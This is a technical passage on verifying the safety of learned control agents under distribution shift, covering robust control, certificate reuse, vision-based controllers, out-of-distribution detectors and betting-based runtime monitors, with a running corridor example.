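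Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, calculate worst-case risks over Wasserstein sets. They treat the problem as a game in which, at each step, the controller picks an action and then an opponent picks the disturbance distribution from the set. The recursion from the original reach-avoid problem still works if the average is replaced by the worst average in the set. The opponent can choose a different distribution at every step, so the result also covers conditions that vary during an episode. If the true distribution is unknown but fixed, the result is still valid but may be more pessimistic than necessary.

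The set contains infinitely many distributions, but Chen and colleagues reduce the search to a manageable calculation. Suppose the old distribution consists of recorded disturbances w₁, …, w_M with frequencies p₁, …, p_M, and the set has radius θ. Written in terms of failure, the worst average risk is the smallest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of

λθ + Σ p_i × max_w [F(w) − λ|w − w_i|],

where F(w) is the risk after disturbance w. The number λ acts as a price per unit of distance. The opponent moves each recorded disturbance to wherever the risk, minus the cost of moving, is highest.

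They tested this on a heater that had to bring a room from about 23.7 °C to between 24.4 and 24.6 °C within 12 steps, with at least 90% probability. The true disturbance was uniform between −0.12 and 0.12 °C, but the program was given only a few samples of it. They repeated each test 100 times with new samples and compared the results with those of an ordinary controller that treated the samples as the true distribution.

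| Samples | Radius θ | Robust controllers that met the 90% target | Ordinary controllers that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 99% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 100% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 99% | 68% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 100% | 74% |
| 40 | 0.005 | 100% | 86% |

Small sampling errors made the ordinary controller much less likely to succeed. In one run with five samples, the sample mean was 0.047 °C too high and the probability of success fell to 35%.

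These results support the robust controller more than its guarantee, which applies only if the true distribution lies in the set. With 40 samples from this uniform distribution, the average Wasserstein distance to the true distribution is about 0.012, more than twice the set's radius of 0.005. The true distribution was therefore usually outside the set, yet the controllers still succeeded. Chen and colleagues note that the theory doesn't guarantee the 100% success rate.

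For systems that only have to stay safe, Chen and colleagues also define a robust barrier certificate. Like the earlier certificate, it may rise by up to c per step, but this limit must hold for every distribution in the set. In a one-variable example with 40 steps, the certificate starts at 4% and rises by at most 0.15 percentage points per step, which gives a failure bound of 10%. In 10,000 simulations, the controller designed for a radius of 0.1 stayed safe in 99.3% of episodes, and the one designed for a radius of 0.01 stayed safe in 91.8%. The method for finding these certificates requires polynomial dynamics. They leave neural-network certificates to future work, along with most of the systems in the earlier sections.

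### Tolerances for statistical bounds

A bound from simulated episodes can include a tolerance for the difference between the simulator and reality. Vincent and colleagues measure this difference by how far the distribution of costs has shifted upward. For a simple count of failures, the tolerance is the largest amount by which the real failure rate may exceed the simulated one, and it is added to the ordinary bound to give the robust bound. For example, 300 simulated episodes without a failure give a bound of 1%, or 1.5% with a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points.

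For the 99% value-at-risk, the same tolerance requires a bound on the 99.5% value in simulation, which takes 598 episodes instead of 299. With a tolerance of one percentage point or more, no number of episodes is enough.

Without a tolerance, more simulation can make the bound less reliable. Suppose the simulator uses u = 0.2 in the corridor but the real value is 0.25, so the failure rate is 0.37% in simulation and 1.1% in reality. A 95% bound from 300 simulated episodes is too low only if the agent never fails in them, which happens about a third of the time. With 1,000 episodes, the bound is too low about 84% of the time, because the extra data bring it closer to the simulated failure rate.

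Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on the simulated robot Ant by changing how much its starting position varied. They used tolerances of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points. Whenever the actual increase in the failure rate was within the tolerance, the bounds were correct at least as often as guaranteed.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses a robust version of conformal prediction to predict, during an episode, whether the whole run will meet its requirements. The method assumes that the f-divergence between the old and new distributions of whole trajectories is at most ε. An f-divergence is the average, under the old distribution, of a function f of the ratio of new to old probability. Setting f(z) = z log z gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives total variation (*Statistical Reachability Analysis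 of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, 2024).

If the distribution of trajectories moves by at most ε in total variation, the probability of any event rises by at most ε. In the earlier warehouse example, the next prediction error exceeded the largest of 99 recorded errors with probability at most 1%, so the new limit is 1% + ε. To keep the limit at 1% when ε = 0.5%, the engineer needs a margin that errors exceed at most 0.5% of the time under the old conditions, such as the largest of 199 recorded errors. If ε is 1% or more, no amount of data can restore a 1% guarantee.

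With a Kullback–Leibler limit of 0.01, the 99 recorded episodes give a guarantee of 2.7% instead of 1%. Restoring the 1% guarantee takes about 630 episodes. More data always help in this case, because an event rare enough under the old conditions stays rare under the new ones.

The published method has similar restrictions. Both the 2023 paper and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) say the method works only for certain combinations of data size, failure probability and shift. The limit ε also applies to the whole trajectory, so it must allow for changes that build up over many steps.

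### Who chooses the size of the change

All these methods take the size of the change as an input. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) assumes that the calibration and deployment distributions differ by at most ε. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that the right tolerance depends on the problem and may be difficult to choose.

The size of a change is easiest to check when the change affects a single physical quantity. An engineer can confirm that u, the probability that a step goes toward cell 6, is still below 0.25 by counting steps in the real corridor. If a fifth of them go toward cell 6, about 230 steps, or around 70 episodes, are enough for 95% confidence. The certificate then gives a bound of 1.23% on the probability of failure per episode. Reaching the same bound by counting failures directly would take more than 240 episodes without a failure.

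Setting a tolerance on the failure rate itself risks circular reasoning. Suppose the simulated agent almost never fails, and an engineer wants to confirm that real episodes fail at most half a percentage point more often than simulated ones. This takes about 600 real episodes without a failure, but those episodes already prove a failure bound of 0.5% without the simulator.

Distances between whole distributions are harder to test. Two samples from the same continuous distribution almost never share a value, so the data can't rule out two distributions that have no values in common. Without further assumptions, no sample is large enough to show that a total variation distance or a Kullback–Leibler divergence is small. Wasserstein distance is easier to bound if disturbances stay within a known range, but the number of samples needed grows steeply with the number of variables.

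Small changes are also hard to detect from one episode. Bian and Abate consider an observer who watches a single episode and guesses which of two equally likely systems produced it. If the total variation distance between the systems' trajectory distributions is D, the best possible observer is right with probability ½ + ½D. At D = 1%, that is 50.5%, yet a change of this size can raise the failure rate from 1% to 2%.

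A successful test is also out of date if the floor gets wetter a month later, so the engineer has to repeat it or run a monitor continuously.

### A changed policy

When only the policy changes, the engineer can compare the old and new policies directly instead of estimating a change in the environment. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) starts with a base policy whose probability of failure in an episode is at most b. In every state, the new policy may choose each action with at most α times the probability the base policy gives it. The new policy's probability of failure in an episode of up to T steps is then at most b × α^T.

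The proof doesn't require a model of the environment. The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each action and each resulting state. Only the action probabilities have changed, each by a factor of at most α, so no episode is more than α^T times as likely as before. Adding up the probabilities of all the episodes that fail gives the bound.

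Suppose the corridor agent's steps toward cell 6 are its own random choices, and retraining raises their probability from 0.2 to 0.25. Then α is 1.25, and the 10-step failure bound rises from 0.34% to 3.2%. The true risk after retraining is 0.97%.

The same argument covers changes in the starting states and the dynamics, if their probabilities also increase by at most a known factor. In the earlier example with two starting cells, the share of starts in cell 4 rose fivefold, from a tenth to a half. Multiplying the old average failure rate of 0.95% by 5 gives a bound of 4.8% on the new rate, which is actually 3.3%.

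For a floor that raises u from 0.2 to 0.3, the factor is 1.5 per step. The methods give very different bounds on the risk of hitting cell 6 within 10 steps:

| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Total variation, T × d | 100% |
| Total variation, sharper limit of Bian and Abate | 65% |
| Probability ratio, α^T | 19.7% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 11% |
| Certificate 2^(x−2) | 6.25% |
| Exact calculation | 2.25% |

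The ratio method is too pessimistic because it assumes that all ten steps become 1.5 times as likely. An agent that moved toward cell 6 every time would arrive after four steps. A path that arrives on the tenth step has seven steps toward cell 6 and three away from it, and the steps away have become less likely. Taking this into account reduces the bound to 3.9%, but requires knowing the layout of the corridor.

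Cloete and colleagues enforce the limit by replacing the new policy's distribution over actions at every step with the closest one that respects the limit, which takes a few milliseconds. The method assumes that both policies draw actions from normal distributions. The adjusted distribution must be narrower than the base policy's, since otherwise the ratio would grow without bound for extreme actions. The base policy must also be random, because if it always chose the same action in a given state, any other action would have an infinite ratio.

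They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a circular hazard. About 10,000 episodes with the base policy gave a failure bound of 0.9%, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁷. They then tried two new policies meant to reach the goal faster, one that learned without regard for the hazard and one that learned with the limit in place.

The guaranteed bound grew very quickly with α, from about 10% at α = 1.12 to 100% near α = 1.25. Over this range, separate tests of 1,000 episodes per setting gave failure bounds of about 2.5% for both policies. This is higher than 0.9% even for the unchanged base policy because the tests used fewer episodes. At α = 100, the policy that learned with the limit still had a measured bound of about 2.5%, while the other policy failed much more often and its average path went through the hazard.

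The policy improved little at values of α that gave a useful guarantee. At α = 1.12, the average successful episode shortened from 14.0 to 13.7 steps, while the failure bound rose elevenfold. For a policy with a single action variable, this value of α allows the average action to move by at most 11% of the base policy's standard deviation. At α = 100, the policy trained with the limit needed 12.0 steps, but the formula gave no guarantee.

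Longer episodes make the problem worse. To keep the failure bound from more than doubling, α can be at most 1.034 for 21 steps, 1.007 for 100 steps and 1.0014 for 500 steps. Cloete and colleagues therefore shortened their episodes by making the robot choose actions a tenth as often and reducing the time limit from 100 steps to 21 after training the base policy. The method is better suited to agents that make a few important decisions per episode than to those that adjust their motors many times a second.

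### A change in known states

Sometimes an engineer knows where a change has occurred but not what it does. Someone may have spilled water in one room of a warehouse, or a vehicle may behave strangely only above a certain speed. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, show how to reuse the old certificate in this situation. Let ρ be the old guaranteed probability of success, C the certificate, and inf C its lowest value over the changed states. If inf C is at least 1, the new guarantee is

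min(ρ, 1 − 1/inf C).

Every visit to a changed state is counted as a failure. Until the agent enters one, the dynamics are the same as before, so the certificate C still falls on average. C is at most 1 at the start, and its infimum over the changed states is m. By Ville's inequality, the probability that C ever reaches m is at most 1/m. If 1/m is larger than the old failure bound 1 − ρ, it becomes the new bound. Otherwise, the old bound still holds, because the changed states all lie where C never had to decrease.

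In the corridor, if the dynamics are unknown from cell 4 onward, m is 9 and the new failure bound is 1/9, or 11.1%. This equals the earlier limit on how often a supervisor would stop the agent at cell 4.

| Cells with unknown dynamics | Lowest value of C | New failure bound | True chance of entering them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 11.1% | 5.9% |
| 3 to 5 | 3 | 33.3% | 23.8% |
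| 2 to 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

If cell 1 changes, C is below 1 there and the method gives no guarantee. This is unavoidable, because the agent has to pass through cell 1 to reach the target.

Lutz and colleagues prove that the same certificate can't give a better guarantee without more information about the change. The change might trap the agent in any changed state it enters, in which case C stays constant there. The certificate conditions allow this only where C is at least 1/(1 − ρ′), where ρ′ is the new success probability. This must hold in the changed state with the lowest C, so ρ′ can be at most 1 − 1/m. A different certificate may still give a better guarantee. With unknown dynamics from cell 4 on, the true worst-case risk is only 5.9%.

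Their main example is a robot in a warehouse with nine rooms. One neural-network policy takes it from room 4 to room 5 with a certified success probability of at least 0.88. When the dynamics in room 2 become unknown, the guarantee falls to 0.70, although room 2 isn't on the route. It falls because C drops to about 3.3 in room 2, and a guarantee of 0.88 requires at least 8.3. Training didn't push C higher there because the original proof didn't require it.

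The robot crosses the whole warehouse by following a series of such policies, each with its own certificate. After the change, the original route through room 2 has no guarantee. The program recalculates the guarantee for each policy and looks for the route whose guarantees have the highest product. The best alternative has a guaranteed success probability of 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62, or 34%. Its failure bound is therefore 66%, which few operators would accept.

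The calculation is fast because the program only has to find a lower limit on C in the changed states, using the same interval bounds as the original verifier. Lutz and colleagues tested nine policies with a change in each of seven rooms, and repeated the tests with five random seeds. Training and proving a new certificate from scratch took 919 seconds on average, around a thousand times as long as reusing the old one. Even when the verifier was given the right answer and only had to check it, the check took about a hundred times as long as reusing the old certificate.

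Reusing the old certificate also gave better guarantees than training a new one. For the two policies whose certificates were high everywhere outside the starting and target rooms, the average guaranteed success probability was 0.65 with the old certificates and 0.53 with new ones. For the other seven policies, training the old certificate further was often worthwhile. This was slower than reusing it unchanged but about ten times faster than training a new one. For routes across the whole warehouse, further training raised the average guarantee from 0.38 to 0.42. Most of the benefit came when the changed room was next to the target, where the guarantee rose from 0.24 to 0.40.

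An engineer can combine this method with the certificate's own slack. Suppose the dynamics are unknown from cell 4 on, and the floor in the rest of the corridor has become slightly slippery, with u = 0.24. V still falls on average in cells 1 to 3, so the failure bound is still 11.1%. The same argument covers a policy that engineers have retrained to act differently only in certain states, because the next state depends on the action. But they have to be sure it acts exactly as before everywhere else. Retraining a neural network usually changes its output at least slightly in every state, so they would need to keep the old network and switch to the new one only in the chosen states.

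## Agents that act on camera images

The certificates so far are functions of the physical state, but many learned agents never receive that state. The warehouse vehicle may have only a camera and a neural network that turns pixels into steering commands. Treating the image as the state doesn't help, because the engineer would then need the probability of every possible next image. Nobody can write that down, since even a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels has 128 variables.

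Engineers therefore usually keep the physical state and add the camera to the model. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a loop of this kind:

1. The camera turns the state x into an image.
2. A perception network turns the image into an estimate of the state.
3. The controller picks an action based on the estimate.
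4. The action and the disturbance determine the next state, where the camera takes the next image.

Fog, poor lighting and a dirty lens affect the first step, in which the agent estimates the state from a camera image. We can write the image as h(x, ω), where x is the state and ω is everything else that affects the image. These conditions don't change the floor or the motors, but they can make the estimate wrong, which leads to a wrong action.

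### Misread images in the corridor

Suppose the corridor agent chooses its direction from a camera image, and a misread image reverses its intended move. If it misreads each image with probability m, it steps toward cell 6 with probability

u = 0.2 × (1 − m) + 0.8 × m = 0.2 + 0.6m.

The certificate V(x) = 3^(x−2) is valid only when u is below 0.25, which means m must be below about 8.3%. When m is 16.7%, u is 0.3, the same as on the slippery floor.

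The 8.3% limit applies in every cell and at every step, whatever has happened before. An average error rate from a set of test images can't show that the agent meets it.

| Images the agent misreads | Chance of failure from cell 2 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37% |
| 5% of images, at random | 0.73% |
| Every image at cell 4, because of glare from a window | 3.0% |
| Every image in one episode in twenty, because of a dirty lens | 5.0% |

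The agent rarely visits cell 4, so only 2.8% of the images from glare-free episodes come from there. An engineer who tests the perception network on those images with glare added at cell 4 will measure an error rate of 2.8%. In service, the glare sends the agent back to cell 4 more often, and the error rate doubles to 5.6%. Both error rates are below 8.3%, but the risk is more than twice the certified 1.23%. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) makes the general point that finding a vision module's failures in isolation isn't enough to determine whether the whole system is safe.

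### A cap on the perception error

If the estimated position is never more than 10 centimetres from the true one, the verifier can check that the certificate's value decreases on average for every estimate within that distance. The proof then relies on this limit on the estimation error instead of a model of the images.

Failure bounds can be proved for some simple image changes. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) bounds each pixel's value under a given set of geometric changes to objects in the scene, then propagates these bounds through the controller and the dynamics to bound the next state. The result covers every image those changes can produce, but no others.

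Another option is to work out how accurate perception has to be, a requirement known as a perception contract, and then test the network against it. Li, Yang and colleagues did this in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) for a landing aircraft and a drone flying through gates. Their method can also identify conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, estimate the cap on perception error from recorded episodes. They divide the state space into regions because a camera's accuracy may vary from place to place. For each region, they record the largest error in each episode and use split conformal prediction to set a cap. The caps' failure probabilities add up to at most 5%, so by the union bound all the caps hold throughout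 a new episode with probability at least 95%. A program then computes every state the system could reach with errors within the caps. If none of these states is unsafe, the probability of failure in an episode is at most 5%.

If the engineer instead uses a certificate with failure bound b, the total failure probability is at most 5% + b. The 5% allowance covers episodes that exceed a cap, and b covers failures in episodes that stay within every cap. Guaranteeing a total below 1% therefore requires an allowance much smaller than 5% and more calibration episodes.

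Geng and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network trained on clear images at nine levels of contrast estimated the car's position, but the test episodes used blurred images. With 2,000 episodes for calibration and seven regions, the caps held in 95.2% of 2,000 further episodes. The computed sets of reachable states were about a fifth smaller in total than those from the best competing method, which varies the cap with time instead of position. The calculation took 256 hours, compared with 48 for that method.

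Both halves of the data contained the blur, so the test shows only that the method can handle poor images that are present during calibration. A lens that gets dirty after calibration breaks the exchangeability that the guarantee requires.

### The effect of a change in lighting

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) measures how lighting affects TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. The network classified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones.

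For each lighting condition, they counted how often the network gave each estimate in each true state. They combined these frequencies with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft to calculate the probability that the aircraft would stray more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn more than 35° away from it. The table shows the worst-case probability over 40 steps when the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

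| Lighting in the first and second 20 steps | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Bright or dark at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the probability an engineer would get by pooling all the images. It is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Watson and colleagues warn that their model is coarse and its exact probabilities deserve some scepticism, but the differences are large.

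They also derive a bound for lighting that changes in an unknown order. If the starting conditions meet a certain requirement, the chance of failure over k stretches of 20 steps is at most 1 − 0.694^k, which is 84% for five stretches. This bound covers any sequence of bright and dark stretches, but not fog, for which they have no table of errors. The calculation assumes that errors at successive steps are independent, given the state and lighting. A dirty lens violates this assumption, and in the corridor it made the risk about seven times as high as random errors did.

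### A generator in place of the camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera with a neural network that generates images. The generator takes the physical state and a few latents, numbers that account for the differences between images of the same state. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network that takes the state and latents as input. A verifier can then bound this network's output over a range of inputs, as it does for a policy that receives the state directly.

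The latents in most generators have no physical meaning, so it is unclear which conditions a proof covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) trains a generator whose latents are physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. The proofs allow each latent to take any value in its range at every step, so they cover both steady and changing conditions.

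They tested their verifier on a car that has to brake before it hits an obstacle. They divided starting distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second into a grid of 10,000 cells. With an older greyscale generator, the best previous method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The new verifier decided every cell in 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Of these, 6,536 were safe for every image the generator could produce, and 3,464 contained a failure. Most of those failures had nothing to do with vision, because even at the model's maximum braking of 7.93 m/s², a car can't stop in time from about 32% of the starting conditions.

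After 550 hours with their own generator, which produces colour images, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. They had not yet analysed most of the remaining cells.

These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they don't cover images taken through a smeared lens if the generator can't produce them. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generator on simulated images, and state that no formal guarantee links it to the camera it replaces.

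### Semi-probabilistic verification

Ma, Wu and colleagues combine a generator with random sampling in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (AAAI 2026). They consider the worst case over images but sample starting states at random, because data on starting states are much easier to collect than a description of all possible images.

The method draws N starting states independently from the distribution in service. For each one, a verifier computes a region that contains every state the agent could reach within K steps, for all values of the latents and for any image within a distance ε of a generated one. If the region contains no unsafe state, that start passes. If n of the N starts pass, then with confidence 1 − δ, a new start is safe for K steps with probability at least

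n/N − √(ln(2/δ)/2N).

The method gives a proof for each sampled start, provided that every real image lies within ε of some image the generator can produce. The generalization from the sampled starts to all starts is statistical. The method also assumes known dynamics without random disturbances, and it proves that the agent avoids unsafe states but not that it reaches its goal.

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts and 95% confidence, so the square root in their formula is 3.0 percentage points. Even if every start passes, the formula can't give a failure bound below 3.0%. The binomial bound for the same 2,000 passes is 0.15%, so this limit comes from the formula. Certifying a 1% bound takes about 18,400 passes without a failure under their formula, compared with 300 under the binomial bound.

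They tested the method on four platforms:

| Platform | Task | Images used to train the generator | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Plane 11, a flight simulator | Taxiing an aircraft | 20,000 | 8 × 16 |
| CARLA, a driving simulator | Following a lane | 20,000 | 8 × 16 |
| F1Tenth, a real car at one-tenth scale | Following a lane in a model city | 400, added to the CARLA images | 8 × 16 |
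| AirSim, a drone simulator | Flying around an obstacle | 20,000 | 64 × 64 |

The aircraft and the cars had to stay within a set distance of the centre of their path. The drone had to stay between 0.2 and 15 metres above the ground and tilt by no more than about 69°. Ma and colleagues also trained the controllers to be easier to verify, by penalising fast growth of the computed region and training more often from difficult starting points. This gave higher certified probabilities of safety than three other safe-learning methods. One of those methods, which has to verify the controller for every possible input, failed completely on the larger drone images.

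The weakest part of the guarantee is the assumption about images. To check it, Ma and colleagues searched for the latents that best reproduced each image in a test set. The average error fell quickly as they increased the number of latents from 2 to 64. But the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over all states and conditions, and a low average doesn't rule out a large error on a few images. If one image in a thousand shows fog that the generator can't reproduce, and its squared error is 0.5, that image adds only 0.0005 to the average.

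### Detectors of unfamiliar images

An engineer can add a detector that stops the vehicle when an image looks unfamiliar. The detector scores each image. Split conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold from normal episodes so that a new normal episode triggers an alarm with probability at most, say, 1%.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves a limit on the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful episode, provided that conditions haven't changed. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) sets the threshold so that the false-alarm rate stays below a chosen level with high confidence over the calibration data. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes its error level as approximate because it omits the finite-sample correction. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, sensor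 drift or a changed environment can invalidate even the false-alarm guarantee.

A low false-alarm rate doesn't limit how many unfamiliar images the detector misses. A program that doesn't use the camera images and raises an alarm in a random 1% of episodes has a 1% false-alarm rate but misses 99% of foggy episodes. The calibration data contain only normal episodes, so they can't be used to distinguish this program from a good detector. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) states that its guarantee applies only to familiar data, because true examples of unfamiliar data are unavailable by definition.

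Detectors of unfamiliar images will inevitably miss some. If haze shifts the distribution of images by 10% in total variation, no detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch more than 11% of hazy images. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) explains that perfect detection is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, and gives methods that work under further assumptions, such as a minimum distance between the two.

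Detectors can also miss unfamiliar images that a person would notice immediately. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used its internal features to detect pictures of dogs. A dog received a higher unfamiliarity score than a familiar image only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Similarly, a network trained only to find a line on the floor may mistake a smear for the line and treat the image as familiar.

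To include a detector in a failure bound, the engineer needs its miss rate under the fault in question. Suppose the detector catches 90% of the corridor episodes with a dirty lens before the agent moves, and stopping is safe. The overall risk then falls from 5.0% to about 0.8%. But the 90% has to come from tests with dirty lenses, and it may not hold for kinds of dirt those tests didn't include.

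## Detecting in service that a certificate no longer holds

A monitor can check the certificate by recording V at every step and testing whether it still falls on average. This can reveal changes that a detector of unfamiliar images can miss, because that detector examines the agent's inputs. For example, if a floor gets wet after certification, V starts to behave differently even if every image looks normal.

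In a system without randomness, a certificate has to fall at every step, so a single rise refutes it. In a random system, it only has to fall on average, so only a pattern over many steps can be evidence against it. In the corridor with u = 0.2, for example, the certificate V(x) = 3^(x−2) is valid, yet V triples on a fifth of all steps, and 36% of episodes contain at least one such step. A crash doesn't refute the certificate either, because 0.37% of episodes end in cell 6 even when the system behaves as certified.

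The monitor also has to keep testing for months, but an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed for a single use. If an engineer repeats the test after every step in a corridor where u is exactly 0.25, so that V neither rises nor falls on average, it will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually.

### Betting against the certificate

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, solve this problem with a betting game. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and repeats four operations:

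1. Before each step, it chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, using only what it has already observed.
2. After the step, it computes a score: the change in V minus the change that the certificate allows on average, divided by a limit on how far this difference can fall below zero. The monitor must fix this limit before the step, so the score is never below −1.
3. It multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ × score.
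4. It raises an alarm if its wealth has reached 1/δ, where δ is the false-alarm probability that the operator accepts.

In the corridor, it is enough to test whether V rises on average, because the bound on hitting cell 6 requires only that it does not. A step toward cell 6 raises V by 2V, and a step toward the target lowers it by 2V/3. Dividing each change by 2V/3 gives scores of 3 and −1 in every cell. The mean score is therefore 3u − (1 − u) = 4u − 1, which is −0.2 at u = 0.2, zero at u = 0.25 and 0.2 at u = 0.3.

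With a stake of 1/15, each step toward cell 6 multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and each step toward the target multiplies it by 0.933. At u = 0.25, the average factor is 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.75 × 0.933 = 1, so the wealth stays constant on average. For any smaller u, it shrinks on average.

The same reasoning covers every stake λ. As long as the certificate's condition holds, the mean score given everything observed so far is at most 0, so the average factor 1 + λ × (mean score) is at most 1. The wealth is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, which also gave the original failure bound, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however long the monitor runs and however it chooses its stakes. For δ = 5%, the alarm threshold is 20.

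The certificate may also hold for a year and then fail. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that the probability of an alarm before the first violation is still at most δ. Their proof uses an imaginary copy of the wealth that stops changing at the first violation. The copy is a supermartingale throughout, and it equals the real wealth whenever the alarm comes before the violation.

Their monitor follows one long run, but corridor episodes last only a few steps. We can carry its betting wealth from each episode to the next, because the proof only requires that no bet has a positive expected gain given the past.

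### Detection delay in the corridor

At u = 0.3, the best fixed stake is (4u − 1)/3 = 1/15. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

0.3 × ln 1.2 + 0.7 × ln 0.933 = 0.0064

per step. Reaching 20 requires a growth of ln 20 = 3.0, which takes about 470 steps. The table gives the same calculation for other values of u, using the best fixed stake for each.

| u in service | True chance of failure | Steps to reach a wealth of 20 | Episodes | Expected failures by then |
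|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.3% | 11,300 | 2,800 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 470 | 100 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 12% | 55 | 9 | 1 |

A violation one-fifth the size takes about 25 times as long to detect. Near the limit of 0.25, the agent can fail dozens of times before the alarm goes off, although its failure rate is then only slightly above the certified 1.23%.

Betting on steps is still much faster than betting on failures. A monitor could instead ignore V, record only whether each episode fails, and bet against the claim that at most 1.23% do. At u = 0.3, it would need about 420 episodes and a dozen failures to reach the same threshold.

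Lowering the false-alarm limit adds relatively little delay. A company with monitors at 100 sites might want at most a 5% chance of any false alarm across all of them. It can set δ to 0.05% at each site. This raises the threshold to 2,000 and the typical delay at u = 0.3 from 470 steps to about 1,190.

Giacobbe and colleagues also prove a limit on the delay. If scores are at most 1 and their mean is at least ε throughout a violation, an account with capital ρ and a constant stake of ε/2 triggers an alarm with probability at least 1 − γ within

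N = (8/ε²) × ln(1/(δργ))

steps. This is very cautious. Dividing the corridor scores by 3 to keep them below 1 gives ε = 0.067 at u = 0.3, and the formula then guarantees a 50% chance of an alarm only after about 6,600 steps.

### Choosing the stake

The best stake depends on the new u, which is unknown. A fixed stake also shrinks the wealth while the certificate holds. With a stake of 1/15, 1,000 steps on a dry floor reduce the wealth to less than a hundred-millionth. If the floor then becomes slippery with u = 0.3, the wealth takes about 3,400 steps to reach 20.

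To avoid this, Giacobbe and colleagues' monitor holds back some of its initial capital and regularly uses it to open new betting accounts. In their tests on control systems, the account opened after 1,024 observations receives a thirtieth of the capital. In the corridor, such an account could raise the alarm about 1,000 steps after the floor changed. This does not affect the false-alarm limit, because the monitor only moves existing capital between accounts.

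Each account bets the stake that would have earned the most on past scores, and bets nothing if those scores add up to zero or less. This limits losses but can delay the response to a change. The scores from 1,000 steps at u = 0.2 add up to about −200, so an account that weights all past scores equally bets nothing until about 1,000 slippery steps have cancelled them. An account that gives recent scores more weight starts betting sooner.

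Neither account works well when the certificate fails only in some states. Suppose u is 0.6 in cell 4 and still 0.2 elsewhere. The failure risk is then 1.7%, above the certified 1.23%. But only 4% of steps start in cell 4, so the mean score over all steps is −0.13, and the stake in an account with equal weights soon drops to zero. Giving more weight to scores from states near the current one fixes this. With bets only in cell 4, at the best stake, detecting the failure would take about 11 visits to that cell, or 78 episodes.

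The monitor can run several kinds of account at once and add up their wealth. If it splits its capital equally among five accounts, a single successful account has to grow five times as much, which at u = 0.3 adds at most about 250 steps to the typical delay of the best account.

### Experimental results

Giacobbe and colleagues tested three ways of weighting past scores on three control systems: a heated building, a pair of water tanks and a linear controller. They set δ = 5% and used at most 32,768 observations per run. The table shows how many of 50 runs raised an alarm and, where at least half did, the median delay in observations.

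| Fault | Share of observations where the certificate fails | Equal weights | More weight to recent scores | More weight to nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, heating 8% weaker | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, heating 12% weaker | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, inflow bursts on 35% of steps | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, inflow bursts on 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
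| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

The building results resemble those from the corridor with one slippery cell. The certificate's condition fails at some temperatures but holds on average over the run, so only the monitor that gives more weight to nearby states raises an alarm. When the linear controller loses 5% of its strength, the condition fails at every observation, but by so little that every method misses the failure in most runs.

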